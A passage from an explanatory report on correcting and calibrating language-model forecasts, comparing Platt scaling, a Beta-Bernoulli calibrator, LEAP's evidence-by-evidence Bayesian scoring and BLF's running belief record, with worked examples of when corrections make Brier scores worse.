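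| Model | One forecast | Average of runs | Platt scaling | Beta-Bernoulli calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.151 | 0.137 |

Averaging barely changed Claude's expected calibration error (0.104 to 0.100), while Platt scaling cut it to 0.034. Averaging improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score almost as much as Platt scaling did, but left its calibration error at 0.097.

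Combining several models can help more than rerunning one, but only if the other models are good and make different mistakes. Models' errors are correlated, which limits the benefit. Halawi and colleagues combined several models' forecasts using a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values, and it scored 0.208 (lower is better), the same as GPT-4 alone. Averaging their full system's forecasts with the human crowd's gave a score of 0.146, slightly better than the crowd's 0.149, even though the system alone was much worse than the crowd.

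### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every forecast of 30%, whatever the question. Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model, with about a billion parameters, that uses both the question and the original forecast. It doesn't need access to the forecasting model's internal activations, so it also works with commercial models.

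It outputs a curve showing how plausible each probability of the event is. The mean of the curve is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. The curve is a mixture of five beta distributions, each set by two numbers, α and β, with a mean of α / (α + β). For example, α = 3 and β = 2 give a mean of 60%, as do α = 30 and β = 20, but the second distribution is much narrower.

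The calibrator can't learn which of these two curves to choose from outcomes alone, because the score for a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the mean. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus, or of market prices over time on Polymarket. They used 7,824 questions for training and another 1,917 to choose the settings.

The calibrator had the best Brier score for all four models in the table, but Platt scaling, with only two fitted numbers, achieved about four fifths of the calibrator's improvement for Claude. The calibrator's advantage is that it can reorder the forecasts. When one event that happened and one that didn't were chosen at random, Claude gave the first a higher probability 72.3% of the time. Platt scaling left this figure unchanged because it never reorders forecasts, while the calibrator raised it to 74.2%.

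The human crowd scored 0.061 on the same questions, so most of the models' shortfall had causes other than poor calibration. The models were also prompted directly for a probability, and a research agent that has read the news may gain less from correction.

### Scoring each piece of evidence separately

A user can also change how the agent reaches its number. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, take the final judgement away from the language model. The model sees one piece of evidence at a time and rates how well it fits each possible answer. A program converts the ratings into likelihoods and combines them with a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing any of the evidence. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest form is

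odds after the evidence = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

where each likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable that piece of evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no.

Suppose the prior for the drone limit is 30%, or odds of 0.43. The ministry's timetable has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the article on firms' objections has a likelihood ratio of 0.7. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 0.43 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.45, a probability of 31%. If two news sites repeat the timetable and the program counts each as new evidence, the probability rises to 50%. LEAP therefore groups items that share a source and keeps one from each group.

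The formula shows how much each item influences the forecast. A reviewer can remove the article and recalculate, which addresses the problem of rationales that leave out what moved the forecast. But the formula doesn't remove bias in the ratings themselves. If the model overstates each of ten ratios by 10%, the combined error multiplies the odds by 2.6 and raises a probability of 30% to 53%.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt containing all the same evidence, on a mixture of forecasting questions and research tasks whose answers already existed. Some tasks had more than two options, so the Brier scores aren't comparable with others in this section.

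| Model | All evidence in one prompt | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 |

LEAP clearly helped two models, helped a third slightly and made almost no difference to the other two, DeepSeek and Gemini. On a smaller set used for detailed tests, it lowered the Brier score from 0.269 to 0.206 and the calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088. Chen and colleagues use the calibration result to explain why DeepSeek and Gemini barely changed, but it can't explain this because LEAP also greatly improved the Brier score on that smaller set.

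The prior had a large effect. Adding it to the single-prompt method improved that method's score from 0.269 to 0.251, which is more than a quarter of LEAP's total gain. Without a prior, LEAP scored 0.281, worse than the single prompt's 0.269.

### Keeping a running record of beliefs

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), in which a language model still makes the judgement but must record its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions at each step. BLF takes up to ten steps, and the final forecast is the average of five runs.

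Murphy tested BLF on 400 ForecastBench questions, half of them market questions and half about data series such as share prices. The scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better.

| Model | Without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 to +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +1.1 to +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

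Nearly all the gain came from the market questions, where the agent also saw the market price or crowd forecast. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the record and 84.2 with it, while the price or crowd forecast alone would have scored 81.5. About half the improvement therefore came from the agent no longer worsening the forecast it was given. The record also cut the typical spread between runs on market questions from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

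Forecasts can still vary between runs. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One run cut its forecast from 65% to 28% because the site used static map images, which might take years to update. The name did not appear, so the average was less accurate than that run's forecast.

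#### Does explicit Bayesian updating help?

Despite its name, BLF doesn't apply Bayes' rule. Murphy tested a version that did, using the evidence BLF had collected for 80 questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. The ratio of the two ratings then updated the odds. The best version using Bayes' rule scored 65.7 on the Brier Index (a Brier score of about 0.117), compared with 70.4 (about 0.088) for BLF. Murphy had tuned the weight given to the evidence on the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the version using Bayes' rule.

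LEAP's results seem to contradict this, but the two studies compared the formula with different baselines. LEAP's baseline read everything in one prompt, while Murphy's updated its estimate after every search. The formula's inputs also differed. Murphy's version started from 50% when no market price was available, and LEAP's did badly without an informative prior. Murphy also scored each search's results together and weakened every update to account for overlapping evidence, whereas LEAP removed items that shared a source.

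The safest conclusion is that a formula can beat a single reading of all the evidence if it has a good prior and doesn't count the same evidence twice. The formula may still do worse than a model that updates as it searches, but nobody has tested LEAP and BLF on the same questions.

### When a correction makes forecasts worse

#### Too few resolved questions

A correction fitted to a small sample partly corrects for chance. Suppose a user estimates the lean from N independent questions and subtracts it from later forecasts. Removing the lean lowers the expected Brier score by lean², but the error in the estimate adds variance / N. With the variance of 0.16 used earlier for signed errors, the correction helps on average only if

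N > 0.16 / lean²

| True lean | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 2 points | 400 |
| 1 point | 1,600 |

Correcting an agent that has no lean can only make its estimates less accurate. A correction based on 20 questions would add an average of 0.008 to its Brier score, about three times as much as a real five-point lean would add. Fitting both a and b takes more data than fitting a alone.

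#### A new model or prompt

A correction applies only to the agent whose past forecasts were used to fit it. *Forecasting with LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two systems from 2024. Schoenegger and colleagues' system leaned towards yes, while Halawi and colleagues' system hedged too much. Correcting the first requires *a* to be negative and correcting the second requires *b* to be above 1, so neither system's correction would suit the other.

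Further training can also remove the error that a correction was meant to fix. In Dai and colleagues' test, Platt scaling improved Qwen3-32B's score from 0.158 to 0.142 (lower is better). A version of the same model trained for forecasting already scored 0.137, and Platt scaling worsened this slightly to 0.138 and raised its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.061. Their version of Platt scaling may partly explain the worse results, because it applies a and b to the probability itself instead of its log-odds, so no values of a and b leave every forecast unchanged.

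Keeping an old correction after an upgrade can make forecasts worse. Suppose a new agent correctly gives each event in a set a 25% probability, but the user still adds the old correction (a = 0.4) to the log-odds. The forecasts rise to 33%, which adds 0.0067 to their expected Brier score. Changing the prompt can also make an old correction wrong. The model in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* gave consistently higher probabilities when the prompt asked for a rationale.

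#### A different subject area

Dai and colleagues fitted their corrections to Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then also tested them on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Platt scaling made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse, raising the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251 and the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still helped, lowering the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228.

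A different mix of outcomes probably explains the failure. After Platt scaling, Qwen3-32B was right on 83% of the original questions even though it ranked them poorly, which suggests that most had the same outcome. It was right on only 60% of the Kalshi questions. A shift suited to questions that mostly resolve no will be too strong where yes is more common.

#### A lean that differs by question type

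A single correction can also harm forecasts that were already right. Suppose an agent's forecasts are eight points too high on politics and correct on economics, with equal numbers of each. The average lean is four points, so the user subtracts four from everything:

| Question type | Lean before | Lean after | Added Brier score before | Added Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +8 | +4 | 0.0064 | 0.0016 |
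| Economics | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Average | +4 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |

If an agent's probability estimates are on average 4 percentage points too high, subtracting 4 points from every estimate improves the overall score but changes a correct 30% on an economics question to 26%. If the estimates were 8 points too high on one subject and 8 points too low on another, the average error would be zero and the user would see no bias to correct.

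Murphy addresses this by adding an offset δ for each source of questions:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p) + δ

BLF tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The correction fits an offset for each source and penalises large offsets, so a source with few questions gets only a small adjustment. Murphy found that the correction brought no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test should have favoured the correction, since it could be fitted using forecasts about the same question at other dates.

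A stricter test is to fit the correction on older questions and score it on newer ones, separately for each type. If it doesn't improve the newer forecasts, the user can set a to 0 and b to 1, which leaves every probability as the agent stated it.
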